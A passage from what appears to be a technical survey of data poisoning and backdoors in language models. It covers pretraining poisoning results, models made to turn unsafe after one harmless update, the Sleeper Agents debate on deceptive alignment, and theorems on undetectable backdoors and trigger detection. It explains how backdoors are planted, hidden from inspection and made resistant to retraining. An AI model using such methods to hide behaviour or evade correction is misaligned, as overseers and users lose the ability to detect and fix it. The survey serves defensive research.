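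These results suggest that an outsider who can place a few thousand pages could plant a backdoor that can survive post-training but hardly ever works, at least in models of these sizes. An insider who could supply 0.1% of the corpus would be far more dangerous. Success rose with model size for both triggers, and the team expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. That worry is reasonable, but the largest model in the study is tiny by commercial standards, and the study left out the further stage of training on high-quality data that many developers now add after pretraining. The planted command was also always the same, and nobody has shown that a more flexible behaviour, such as writing subtle flaws suited to each customer's code, would survive as well.

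### When one harmless update brings the behaviour out

The return of the Llama backdoors raises the further problem that a model might behave well on every possible input, with or without a trigger, and still behave badly after a single update. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that such models exist and that no test of outputs can identify them, even with unlimited queries.

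A model with two weights shows how this is possible. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, so its output is w₁w₂x. In a balanced version both weights are 1. In a lopsided version w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01. Both versions return exactly x for every input. Now let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product w₁w₂. The gradient is gw₂ on the first weight and gw₁ on the second, so one step of gradient descent gives

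w₁ → w₁ − ηgw₂ and w₂ → w₂ − ηgw₁

Suppose ηg = 0.0002 in both versions. In the balanced version, both weights fall to 0.9998, so the output becomes 0.9996x. In the lopsided version, w₁ hardly changes but w₂ falls from 0.01 to −0.01, so the output becomes almost exactly −x.

Bakman and colleagues use the same freedom in larger networks. They multiply one layer by a matrix A and the next by its inverse, which leaves every output unchanged but changes how the network responds to an update. Under mild conditions, for any given data, however harmless, and any forbidden answer, they can choose A so that a single training step on that data makes the network give that answer. The number of forbidden answers they can hide in a network this way grows in proportion to its number of spare parameters.

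They also built language models with this property. One, an altered version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, gave safe responses to 95.4% of the harmful requests in a standard test. After one update on 32 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples, it gave safe responses to only 8.5%. The original model stayed at about 97% after the same update. Some other harmless data also made the altered model less safe, but an update on mathematics problems left it at 92.3%. The altered language models didn't behave identically to the originals before the update, so a thorough enough test might in principle have told them apart.

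Poisoned data alone has not produced a model that answers well until a harmless update makes it answer badly. Bakman and colleagues produced one by changing the training objective, which an attacker can do only by controlling training. At each step, their program simulated the harmless update and rewarded the model for good answers before it and bad answers after it. Ordinary gradient descent has no term for behaviour after a future update, so poisoned data would have to create the weakness as a side effect. The team leaves attacks through data alone to future work and doesn't claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models.

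In the two-weight model, data alone cannot produce the lopsided version if the weights start out equal, because each training step changes both by the same amount whatever the data. Someone who can edit the weights can create it immediately. This argument doesn't apply to large networks, because they start from unequal random weights and developers usually train them with optimisers that follow different rules. The *Winter Soldier* experiment also showed that texts can be optimised for their effect on a model's weights instead of for their meaning. It seems unlikely that an outsider could build a precise one-step weakness in this way, but nobody has ruled it out.

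Poisoned data alone can cause a milder version of the problem. Hu and colleagues' poison had little visible effect until they fine-tuned the model on clean data. Even then, the behaviour took thousands of updates to emerge and still needed its trigger. Anyone offering a guarantee should therefore specify which later updates it covers. If customers may fine-tune the model, a guarantee about the released weights doesn't cover the versions they will use.

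### What planted backdoors show about honest training

People have used these experiments as evidence for three different claims:

- **Existence.** Some settings of a network's weights behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.
- **Stability.** Once a model has such weights, later training tends to leave the bad behaviour in place.
- **Discovery.** Training on honest data would arrive at such weights without anyone planting them.

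Any successful backdoor proves the existence claim. The evidence for stability is mixed, as the Llama results show, but some backdoors clearly survive a good deal of clean training. A planted backdoor gives very little support to discovery, the claim that would refute a guarantee about R(D), because the experimenters put the behaviour there themselves. Hubinger says in the AXRP interview that the project studied what would follow if a model were deceptive and wasn't designed to estimate how likely that is.

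Critics thought many readers would miss this. In the comments on the post announcing Hubinger and colleagues' paper, a commenter writing as TurnTrout imagined the reverse experiment, in which researchers train a model to be kind in certain situations and then find the kindness hard to remove. Few people would conclude from this that future AI systems will be safely and permanently kind. Hubinger replied that such a result would be informative, and that the paper claimed only that deception *might* be hard to remove. His defence is fair, but in making it he concedes that the paper is not evidence for discovery.

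Another argument in the debate drew on an older experiment in which researchers deliberately steered a network towards bad solutions. They found many that fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task got 98.5% right, so it missed these solutions. This shows that even if many bad solutions exist, training may not end up at one. It doesn't prove that training would also miss deceptive solutions, since a deceptive model does well on new examples of the familiar kind.

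Nora Belrose also objected to the stability claim. Belrose argued that a truly deceptive AI would pursue its goal in many different situations, whereas these models reacted to a single cue. Safety training would more easily find and alter a disposition that thousands of situations could activate. Hubinger answered that the models had shown some consistent behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger's stronger point was that the backdoor was more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned about deceiving the training process, and that both changes seemed to bring the models closer to real deception.

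That part of the reply now looks weaker. One of the paper's authors, commenting as SoerenMind, pointed out at the time that the team had never tested whether irrelevant reasoning would have had the same effect. In the later Llama experiments, distilled reasoning made backdoors weaker, and model size showed no reliable effect. ARC likewise says its theorems on backdoors are relevant to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy between the two holds. Planted backdoors still show that safety training can fail without anyone noticing, but not that a deceptive model that arose naturally would be especially hard to correct.

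Most of these objections are much weaker against poisoning, because the poisoner supplies the discovery step and it no longer matters whether honest training would have taken it. Dan H, another commenter on the Sleeper Agents post, made a similar point, that malicious poisoning of pretraining data is far easier to argue for than natural deception. The argument still requires that poisoned data can produce the bad model and that post-training will leave it bad. Hu and colleagues demonstrated both in the same models, for one fixed command and with an attacker controlling 0.1% of the corpus. Their result is compatible with every model in R(D) being safe, but a developer who accepts it cannot promise that clean post-training makes every model in R_k(D) safe when k is that large.

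## Which models poisoned data can and cannot reach

Proving that a model lies outside R_k(D) requires a theorem, not just failed attacks. Most of the available theorems concern models far simpler than a language model, but they give a fairly clear idea of which changes are easy for a poisoner to make and which are difficult or impossible.

### When two gradients cancel

Gradient descent comes to rest at weights where the average gradient over all the data is zero, because a step taken there changes nothing. Lu and colleagues build a definition on this. Let s be the poison share and w the weights that an attacker would like the model to have. Then w is reachable at share s if some permitted poison satisfies

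(1 − s) · g_honest(w) + s · g_poison(w) = 0

where the two terms contain the average gradients at w over the honest and the poisoned data. Their Theorem 1 puts this geometrically. Collect all the average gradients that permitted poison could produce at w. The weights are reachable exactly when one of these, scaled by s, cancels the honest gradient scaled by 1 − s. Raising s can only add reachable weights. If no dataset whatsoever has a zero gradient at w, no amount of poison reaches it.

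The smallest example is a model with a single weight θ, which estimates the average of some numbers between −1 and 1. With the squared loss ½(θ − x)², the gradient is θ − x, so training settles at the average of the data. Suppose the honest numbers average 0 and the poisoned ones average m. The condition becomes

(1 − s)θ + s(θ − m) = 0, which gives θ = sm

Since m lies between −1 and 1, an attacker who supplies a share s of the data can produce only estimates from −s to s. An attacker who wants an estimate of 0.5 has to supply half the data, with every poisoned number equal to 1. An attacker with 1% of the data can't raise the estimate above 0.01. An estimate of 1.5 is impossible even for someone who writes the whole dataset.

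The trigger weight v in the earlier linear classifier is different because no honest row contains the trigger. The honest gradient on v is therefore always zero, and the condition is met wherever the poison's own gradient is zero. In that example, this happens at v = −2 for any poisoned share above zero. One poisoned row in ten billion would be enough if training continued until v stopped changing. In a run of limited length, the number of steps taken on poisoned rows still matters, which is why the attack needed 69 of them.

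Which models an attacker can reach also depends on the loss function. For a two-class linear classifier trained on −log p, Lu and colleagues derive an exact threshold for the number of poisoned examples needed. Let h = w · g_honest(w), which is positive if a training step on the honest data would shrink the weights w and negative if it would enlarge them. A poisoned example can offset the shrinking by at most about 0.28, however extreme its features, because its loss is almost flat once the model classifies it confidently. The attacker therefore needs at least h/0.28 poisoned examples for each honest one. If h is 0.14, that is one poisoned example for every two honest ones.

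If h is negative, there is no threshold, and any share above zero is enough as long as the attacker can use features of any size. By the formula, h is negative for every classifier that gets all the honest examples right. So the threshold limits attacks that visibly break the model, but it gives no protection against the models a backdoor attacker wants, which pass every test on honest data.

### Out-of-reach weights and bad behaviour

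Lu and colleagues also tried to reach chosen weights in real networks. They damaged a trained image classifier by editing its weights and optimised poisoned images so that the gradients would cancel at the damaged weights. They then retrained the network from scratch on the honest and poisoned images.

One test used ResNet-18, a standard network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Editing the network's weights directly lowered its accuracy by 21.7 percentage points. Reaching those weights through data should take about 1.29 poisoned images per honest one, according to the two-class formula, which predicted the results best. The bound proved for ten classes is about a quarter of that. Retraining with only three poisoned images per hundred honest ones could not reach those weights, but it reached others that lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, more than half as much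 as the direct edit.

A safety guarantee is about behaviour, and many settings of the weights can produce the same bad behaviour. To prove the behaviour unreachable, a developer would have to rule out all of them. The definition extends naturally to a set of targets, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that checking a large set may be computationally infeasible.

Their results also show that a failed attack is weak evidence of what poisoning cannot do. The best earlier method, which also poisoned three images per hundred, had lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 6.0 points, less than half the drop in their results.

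Restricting the poisoned data reduces the damage. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, with one poisoned image for every ten clean ones, poisoning lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points instead of 64 when the poisoned pixels had to stay within the range found in real images.

### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum define a model's memorization capacity as the maximum number of extra rules it could hold without getting any honest input wrong.

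Let H be the set of all classifiers that the learner can choose from, and let h* be the correct one. The learner can memorise m irrelevant sets if there are m separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_m with the following property. For every way of choosing labels b₁, …, b_m, each +1 or −1, H contains a classifier ĥ such that

ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 over honest inputs

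The memorization capacity is the largest such m. The learner can give these sets any labels and still classify all honest data correctly.

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and H contains every rule that switches its answer at most ten times over that range. The correct rule switches four times, which leaves six switches. An exception at a single point takes two, one to change the answer and one to change it back, so H includes rules that differ from the correct one at three points. A random honest input has probability zero of landing on any of these points, so no test on honest data would find them.

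Manoj and Blum apply this to backdoors by counting only sets of inputs with a trigger added. If the capacity is at least 1, an attacker can plant a backdoor with a fixed number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones the learner has. With a capacity of m, the attacker can plant m backdoors with different triggers at once. If the capacity is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed.

Large models tend to have ample capacity. If a linear classifier has 1,000 features but the honest data vary in only 900 directions, its capacity is at least 100. No one has calculated the figure for a language model, but a related measurement suggests that there is plenty of room for a backdoor. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 13 billion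 parameters could store about 47 billion bits. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contain about 420,000 tokens, or at most 7 million bits if there are 100,000 possible tokens. Memorising the documents word for word would use about 0.015% of the model's storage.

This comparison is only suggestive. Morris and colleagues measured total storage, and the storage of a model trained on a huge corpus is probably already full. Storing a backdoor may then make the model's predictions on other inputs slightly worse, whereas Manoj and Blum's definition requires perfect agreement on clean inputs. But a loss of 0.015% of storage would be very hard to notice.

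### Does the reachable set collapse?

Poisoning doesn't generally reduce a reachability-based guarantee to a worst-case one. For that to happen, R_k(D) would have to contain every model the network could represent. It does in at least one case, the least-squares model with no cap on the size of the poisoned values.

A model that combines the two small examples has two weights, θ for the average and v for the trigger. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can move θ by at most 0.01 but can move v all the way to −2. A guarantee that θ stays within 0.05 of the honest average still holds under this attack, but a guarantee that the trigger has no effect fails. R_k(D) is still a thin strip in the space of all weights, narrow in the direction of θ and long in the direction of v, which the honest data leave free.

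A guarantee about every reachable model collapses as soon as poisoned data make one bad model reachable, even if nearly all conceivable models remain out of reach. How much of a guarantee still holds depends on whether the honest data constrain the behaviour it covers, so a developer should assess each promised property separately.

Some limits on what poisoned data can do offer little protection. In the model that Seddik and Seddik solve exactly, the attack success rate can't reach 100% at small poison shares, however strong the trigger. The clean data hold the classifier's main direction in place, and random variation along that direction makes the attack fail on a few triggered inputs. But the upper limit on the success rate is never below about 97.7%.

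### What an attacker can find

A poisoned dataset that leads to a given model may exist without anyone being able to find it, though for some models finding it is not a serious obstacle. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) gives a method that provably approaches any attainable target classifier, with upper and lower bounds on the number of poisoned points. Lu and colleagues' method also finds effective poison, but they acknowledge that it requires knowing a lot, including the clean training data and the network's architecture.

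Other work compares a poisoner with an attacker who takes part in training and reports false gradients, which looks like a much stronger position. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that when many users train personalised models together, false data can achieve whatever false gradients can, provided the system learns accurately when it has enough data. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, constructed data points that reproduce malicious gradients in ordinary neural networks. In a worst-case setting, as little as 1% poisoned data reduced a network to random guessing. This attack aimed at general damage, which is a cruder goal than a chosen hidden behaviour.

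Matching a gradient precisely is much harder. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) examines attempts to fake a training record by swapping in different data with nearly the same gradients. Current methods cannot match the gradients closely enough to fool a verifier, though infinitely many suitable batches may exist in theory. The search is probably harder still for text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel. But a poisoner may not need a precise match. The texts in *Winter Soldier* only roughly imitated the effect of training on the secret, and the models still learned something about it.

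An attacker can also plant a backdoor without knowing which features the honest data use. Manoj and Blum prove that if a linear classifier has many more features than the honest data use, and the honest classes are clearly separated, a random direction will very probably work as a trigger.

### Which targeted attacks fail

Some attacks have no trigger and aim only to make the model misclassify one chosen input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 of these on CIFAR-10, repeating each with eight random starts. Each attack made imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images so that the model would give a particular wrong label to one of 100 aeroplane pictures. The average success rate was 79%, but about 59% of the attacks worked every time and about 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

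The team can predict much of this difference without running an attack. They train the network on clean data from many random starts and record how often it labels the target picture correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplane pictures that were labelled correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 labelled correctly least often. The finished model's confidence did not help predict success, because it averaged above 99% for both hard and easy targets.

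Adding more poison did not make up for a hard target. In a test on ten hard and ten easy pictures, raising the poisoned share of the training data from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate on the hard pictures from 64% to only about 73%. Attacks on the easy ones already succeeded 70% of the time at 0.1%.

Xu and colleagues also used Lu and colleagues' threshold to calculate the minimum poison share for each wrong label. For the label that was hardest to give to aeroplanes, this minimum averaged 0.24%. The attacks used 1%, about four times as much, and still failed 43% of the time, so the threshold doesn't explain these failures. Perhaps the attack method failed to find poison that would have worked, or perhaps the true minimum is well above the calculated one. A developer who wants to prove an attack impossible needs to know which explanation is right.

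The predictions also failed on a larger dataset with 200 classes, where attacks sometimes worked better on the pictures predicted to be hardest to attack. The team suspects that the network had too few examples of each class to learn it well. They left out backdoors because the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends largely on its trigger, so developers can't use these results to predict which backdoors will fail.

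### What training actually learns

Even when the attacker has suitable poison, training may not produce the intended model. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a tool-use backdoor in an agent built on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the random seed determined whether a run succeeded, and the training loss did not show whether it had.

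A model that training produces with one seed in three is a member of R_k(D), but a developer who tests four runs has about a 20% chance of missing it. A guarantee can benefit from training sometimes failing to learn the poison only if it allows a stated share of seeds to produce bad models.

More poison doesn't always help the attacker either. In *SilentCall*, the benign data taught the model to behave normally without the trigger. If the poison outnumbers the benign examples, the bad behaviour starts to show in ordinary use, so the attacker needs the benign data to keep the backdoor hidden.

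Some trigger rules are too hard for a model to learn in training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed hostile reply to certain lists of 16 numbers. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, each number had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

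With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models distinguished new triggers from other lists 86–94% of the time in the easy version, but only 50–51% of the time in the hard version, which is no better than guessing. They still got 82–87% right on the hard lists they had trained on, because they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

Networks of this size can presumably compute such a sum, so weights that follow the hard rule should exist. Those weights would fit the poisoned examples at least as well as the memorised answers did, but gradient descent doesn't find them. Kaneko proves a general version of this result for poison that conveys the rule only through its labels. If no efficient algorithm can learn a trigger rule from examples, no efficient training procedure can plant it, because such a procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning the rule. The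 theorem doesn't cover poisoned inputs optimised to carry information about the secret, or attackers who control the weights or the randomness of training.

### Abilities the model lacks

A planted behaviour also can't require abilities the model lacks. If a model can't plan a multi-step deception, no trigger will make it carry one out. A small amount of poisoned data can change when and for whom a model uses its abilities, but is unlikely to give it new ones. If a model has trained on millions of programs and still can't write a working exploit, a few hundred more documents probably won't teach it to.

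This limit has exceptions. An attacker who controls a large share of the data can teach a new skill as the developer would. An attacker can also do the difficult part in advance. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned only had to reproduce a command the attacker had written, not work out how to take over a computer. A guarantee based on a model's limited ability therefore covers behaviour that requires the model to adapt, but not fixed outputs that it can memorise.

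Whether a model can carry out a planted behaviour depends on the finished model's abilities, because later clean training can teach the skills the behaviour needs, as it did for Hu and colleagues' agents. So a developer can't dismiss poison in an early training stage on the grounds that the model is still too weak to act on it. A developer who argues that the finished model is too weak also has to make that argument again for each more capable model trained on the same data.

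### Where the theorems stop applying to language models

Lu and colleagues' definition describes weights at which the gradient is zero, so training would stop changing them. Developers usually stop pretraining after a planned amount of text, while the gradient is still not zero. With the 69 poisoned rows in the linear trigger example, training would have settled only at v = −2, but the backdoor already worked at about −1. So a proof that an attacker can't make training settle at certain weights doesn't rule out the models that training passes through on the way to them.

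For neural networks, crossing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, and the threshold becomes less informative as the number of possible outputs grows. The formula gives 0.28 for two classes and about 8.4 for a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens. The minimum amount of poison for a given h is therefore about 30 times lower for the language model, so the theorem rules out far less.

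Manoj and Blum's results assume two labels, a correct rule the learner can represent, and a learner that makes as few training errors as possible. Text rarely has a single correct next token, so a language model can't reach zero error even on clean data. It is also unclear which phrases have probability zero in honest text. Their work explains why spare capacity makes backdoors possible, but it doesn't give developers a number to calculate for a language model.

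The gap between theory and experiment is widest when a model is trained in stages. If poison enters only during pretraining, the last stage's poison share is zero and its gradients come entirely from clean data, so Lu and colleagues' condition for that stage is the same as if nobody had poisoned anything. Yet Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived three clean stages. Clean training of a large network could settle at many different sets of weights, and the earlier poison can influence which of them the network ends up near. To cover this case, a theorem would have to account for the whole path of training, including where each stage starts.

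## Whether poisoned data can produce provably hidden backdoors

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can build a network with a backdoor that no practical test will reveal, even to someone who can read every weight. If poisoned data could make ordinary training produce such a network, inspecting the finished model would give developers little protection against an attacker who can only poison the data. No known attack does this, and a theorem from October 2026 rules out one version of it.

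### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in the bank's tests. But the firm has kept a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The firm can sell this service to applicants.

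Their definition compares honest training, which produces a model, with the attacker's procedure, which produces a model and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure a given model came from much better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. In the black-box version, the tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also sees all the weights.

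This definition limits which safety properties an undetectable backdoor can break. If an efficient test can check a property, backdoored models must pass the test about as often as honestly trained ones, because otherwise the test could be used to tell the two apart.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The attacker adds a small component to the model that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. The construction works with any classifier. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree, and seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. The construction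 doesn't hide the added component from someone who reads the weights, so the proof covers only black-box testing.

### Rigging the random weights

The second construction survives white-box inspection, but only in a much simpler kind of network. It has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

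where x is the input and g and b are the unit's random numbers. The attacker picks a secret direction s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. This flips the sign of every hidden unit, and so flips the model's answer. Under the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell these rigged weights from honest random ones.

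The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a proof that the firm followed the agreed procedure would not help unless it also covered the randomness. As with the earlier attack on the data order, a guarantee that allows for a tiny share of bad seeds can be true of honest training and still fail under this attack. The bank could block the attack by supplying the random numbers itself.

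This backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other and recover s. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (by Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa) also reports that a skilled outsider without the key can efficiently find alterations that fool this model at least as well as those made with the key.

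Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that someone who can edit a network can protect it completely from later training. For any network, they construct another that is one layer deeper, computes the same function, and has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then never changes it. (An owner who tried to fine-tune it would probably notice that nothing was happening.)

They say little about poisoned data. An attacker could in principle use it to plant a backdoor, but they think the backdoor would probably be detectable, because existing statistical tests pick up the traces that poisoned examples leave in a network.

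### The 2026 extensions to deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to networks with many layers. Suppose a unit in the first layer multiplies 100 input numbers by 100 random weights and adds up the results. Anyone who can split the weights into two groups with almost equal sums can add 1 to every input whose weight is in one group and subtract 1 from every other input, and the unit's output will hardly change. Finding a very even split is hard for someone who is given the weights, but it is easy to choose the split first and then draw weights that fit it. The attacker does this for every unit in the first layer, using the same split each time.

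The attacker can then turn any input into a quite different one that the network treats almost identically. This is weaker than a full backdoor because the attacker can't choose the network's output. The theorem also requires a random, frozen first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models train their first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

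In return, the hiding is statistical, meaning that even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in distinguishing rigged models from honest ones. For a first layer that compresses n inputs into m units, the bound on this advantage is roughly √(m/n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the advantage to 1% requires 10,000 inputs for every unit. The team's demonstration on small pictures of clothing compressed 784 pixels into 256 units, a ratio at which the bound guarantees very little.

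If honest training produces a bad model with probability at most δ, and the rigged models are within a statistical distance ε of honest ones, then rigged training produces a bad model with probability at most δ + ε. So when ε is small, a guarantee that holds for nearly all honestly trained models also holds for nearly all models with a statistically hidden backdoor. Nearly all honest networks of this kind already contain such pairs of inputs, and the trainer only learns where they are by rigging the training. A guarantee that no such pair exists is therefore false even for honest training, and the attacker breaks the weaker claim that nobody can find one.

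Two other papers use image classifiers that people deploy. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, take a trained classifier, add a weak signal to its last layers along a secret direction, and mask it with random noise. On CIFAR-10 images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Across all the team's tests, three detection methods had an average advantage of only 0.12, where 0 is guessing. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has only the noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would no longer naturally produce this copy. The objection also matters in practice, because a developer who kept the original weights could compare the files. Eggen's team changes only the output layer of a trained network and conjectures, without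 proof, that the change is undetectable.

For language models, the main result is theoretical. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) assume that even honest developers scramble their models before release to protect trade secrets. An attacker can then hide a backdoor in the scrambling.

| Construction | What the attacker must control | Who can't detect it |
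|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The network's structure and weights | Efficient testers limited to queries |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random hidden weights | Efficient testers who see the weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer | Any tester, up to a small advantage |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights after training | Efficient testers without the original weights |
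| Eggen and colleagues | The output layer after training | Efficient testers (conjectured) |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The scrambling step after training | Efficient testers who see the weights |

Every attacker in the table has more control than someone who can only write training data.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender doesn't have to find the backdoor in advance. It may be enough to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano and colleagues study this task as a game:

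1. The attacker chooses a source of random inputs and an original function f. It must come from a class F of functions that answer yes or no.
2. Chance draws one input x* from the source to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a fresh random input, or f* and the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can try it on more random inputs, and has to say which case it is.

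The trigger x* must be random, and the attacker must commit to f before seeing it. An attacker who chose the trigger could make the two cases symmetrical, as ARC's argument about unrestricted attackers showed. If the attacker saw a random trigger before choosing f, they could pick an f that already has an exception at x* and present the version without the exception as the backdoored one.

The outcome depends on the VC dimension of F, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible combination of answers. The earlier class of rules that switch their answer at most ten times between 0 and 1 has VC dimension 11. Ten switches are enough to produce any combination of answers at eleven points, but twelve points with alternating answers would need eleven switches.

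If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of being right is

1 − c · ε · VC(F)

where c stays between two fixed constants, or one half if that is larger. The defender is almost always right when ε is small compared with 1/VC(F), and not otherwise.

The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender collects the function's outputs on a limited number of random inputs, trains a fresh function on them, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the given function on the given input, the defender calls that input a trigger. Suppose the VC dimension is 11 and ε is one in a million. Each fresh function can then learn from 200,000 outputs with at most a 20% chance that any of them comes from an input where f and f* differ. The majority vote corrects for the functions trained on such inputs, so the overall chance of error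 is provably at most about 0.02%.

Relearning fails when ε is too large because the attacker can use a set of inputs on which F allows every combination of answers. If the attacker changes only the answer at the trigger, the original answer can't be inferred from the answers on the other inputs. According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of weights. For relearning to work on a model with 13 billion weights, the backdoor would therefore have to affect far fewer than one input in 13 billion.

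### When the defender has limited time

The best relearning method takes exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class F, a realistic defender can still win by using that algorithm instead. In some cases defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree's output depends on a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long chain, so the defender only has to count the questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, for example, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 or more questions deep.

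For general circuits, which are roughly as expressive as neural networks, every efficient defender fails. The attacker starts with a function that uses a secret key to give random-looking answers, then makes a "punctured" key that gives the same answers everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing about the answer there. The backdoored program uses the punctured key and contains the opposite of the original answer for the trigger. The attacker scrambles both programs using indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes any two programs with the same behaviour indistinguishable. The two programs differ only at the trigger, and no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing which one they have. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

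### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues designed the game to formalise the comparison between backdoors and deceptive alignment. In this comparison, f represents the cooperative model, f* the deceptive one, and x* the clue that training is over. Checking inputs one at a time suits this problem because a developer can monitor a model while people use it.

ARC acknowledges that the analogy between backdoored and deceptive models is imperfect. A deceptive model's trigger isn't chosen at random, because it depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation. Relearning is also a poor defence if ordinary training produced the deception, because training a fresh model might produce it again. ARC says that its winning strategy seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy. It has more hope for methods that look at how a model arrived at its answer, such as counting questions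 in a decision tree, but it has few examples of these.

For poisoning, the analogy fails in different places. A poisoner picks the trigger deliberately, which the game's rules don't allow. But relearning looks more promising against poisoning than against natural deception. If fresh models learn only from answers to ordinary inputs, and the trigger never appears in those inputs, they have no examples of the backdoor to learn from. In the linear classifier, v would stay at 0. This is less certain in large networks, because the *Winter Soldier* experiment showed that a model can learn a behaviour from text that doesn't contain it.

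ARC suggests a version of the game in which the original function must be learned from a dataset that the attacker can partly alter. The question is then whether an attacker limited to poisoning the data can still use cryptography to hide a backdoor.

### To plant a rule is to teach it

Kaneko asks whether poisoned data could install a trigger rule that the attacker can use but no efficient defender can work out. Poisoned data cannot do this if it conveys the rule only through its labels.

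A training procedure that plants a rule from labelled examples has also learned the rule, because the finished model's behaviour shows which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and reacts wrongly to 2% of other inputs, the defender can expect a copy that is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

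Adding a secret key doesn't protect the rule. If the key is part of the input or the system prompt, the defender can read it. If it is in neither, it can only have affected the weights through the labels, and the same argument applies.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The labels are the only thing in training that depends on the trigger rule. The starting weights, the seed and the settings don't, and the poisoned inputs come from the same source as the inputs on which the attacker will use the backdoor.
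- The defender knows the training procedure, has the model's weights, and has enough labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers.
- The model recognises triggers by itself, without calling an outside program.

In the experiments, the defender fine-tuned a copy of the same base model to detect triggers. With the easy rule about lists of numbers, the attacker's and the defender's accuracy rose together. For Gemma-2-9B, the attacker reached 62% and the defender 59% with 100 poisoned triggers, 83% and 79% with 1,000, and 94% and 93% with 10,000. With the hard rule, which the attacker's models had failed to learn, the defender's accuracy also stayed at about 50%. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for full cryptographic strength, so this result shows only that fine-tuning fails to learn the hard rule. A specialised algorithm might still succeed.

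Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Defenders recovered these rules with 80–88% accuracy, compared with 79–90% for the attackers. Designing the attacks to get past particular detectors did not make their rules harder to learn from examples.

### What the theorem leaves open

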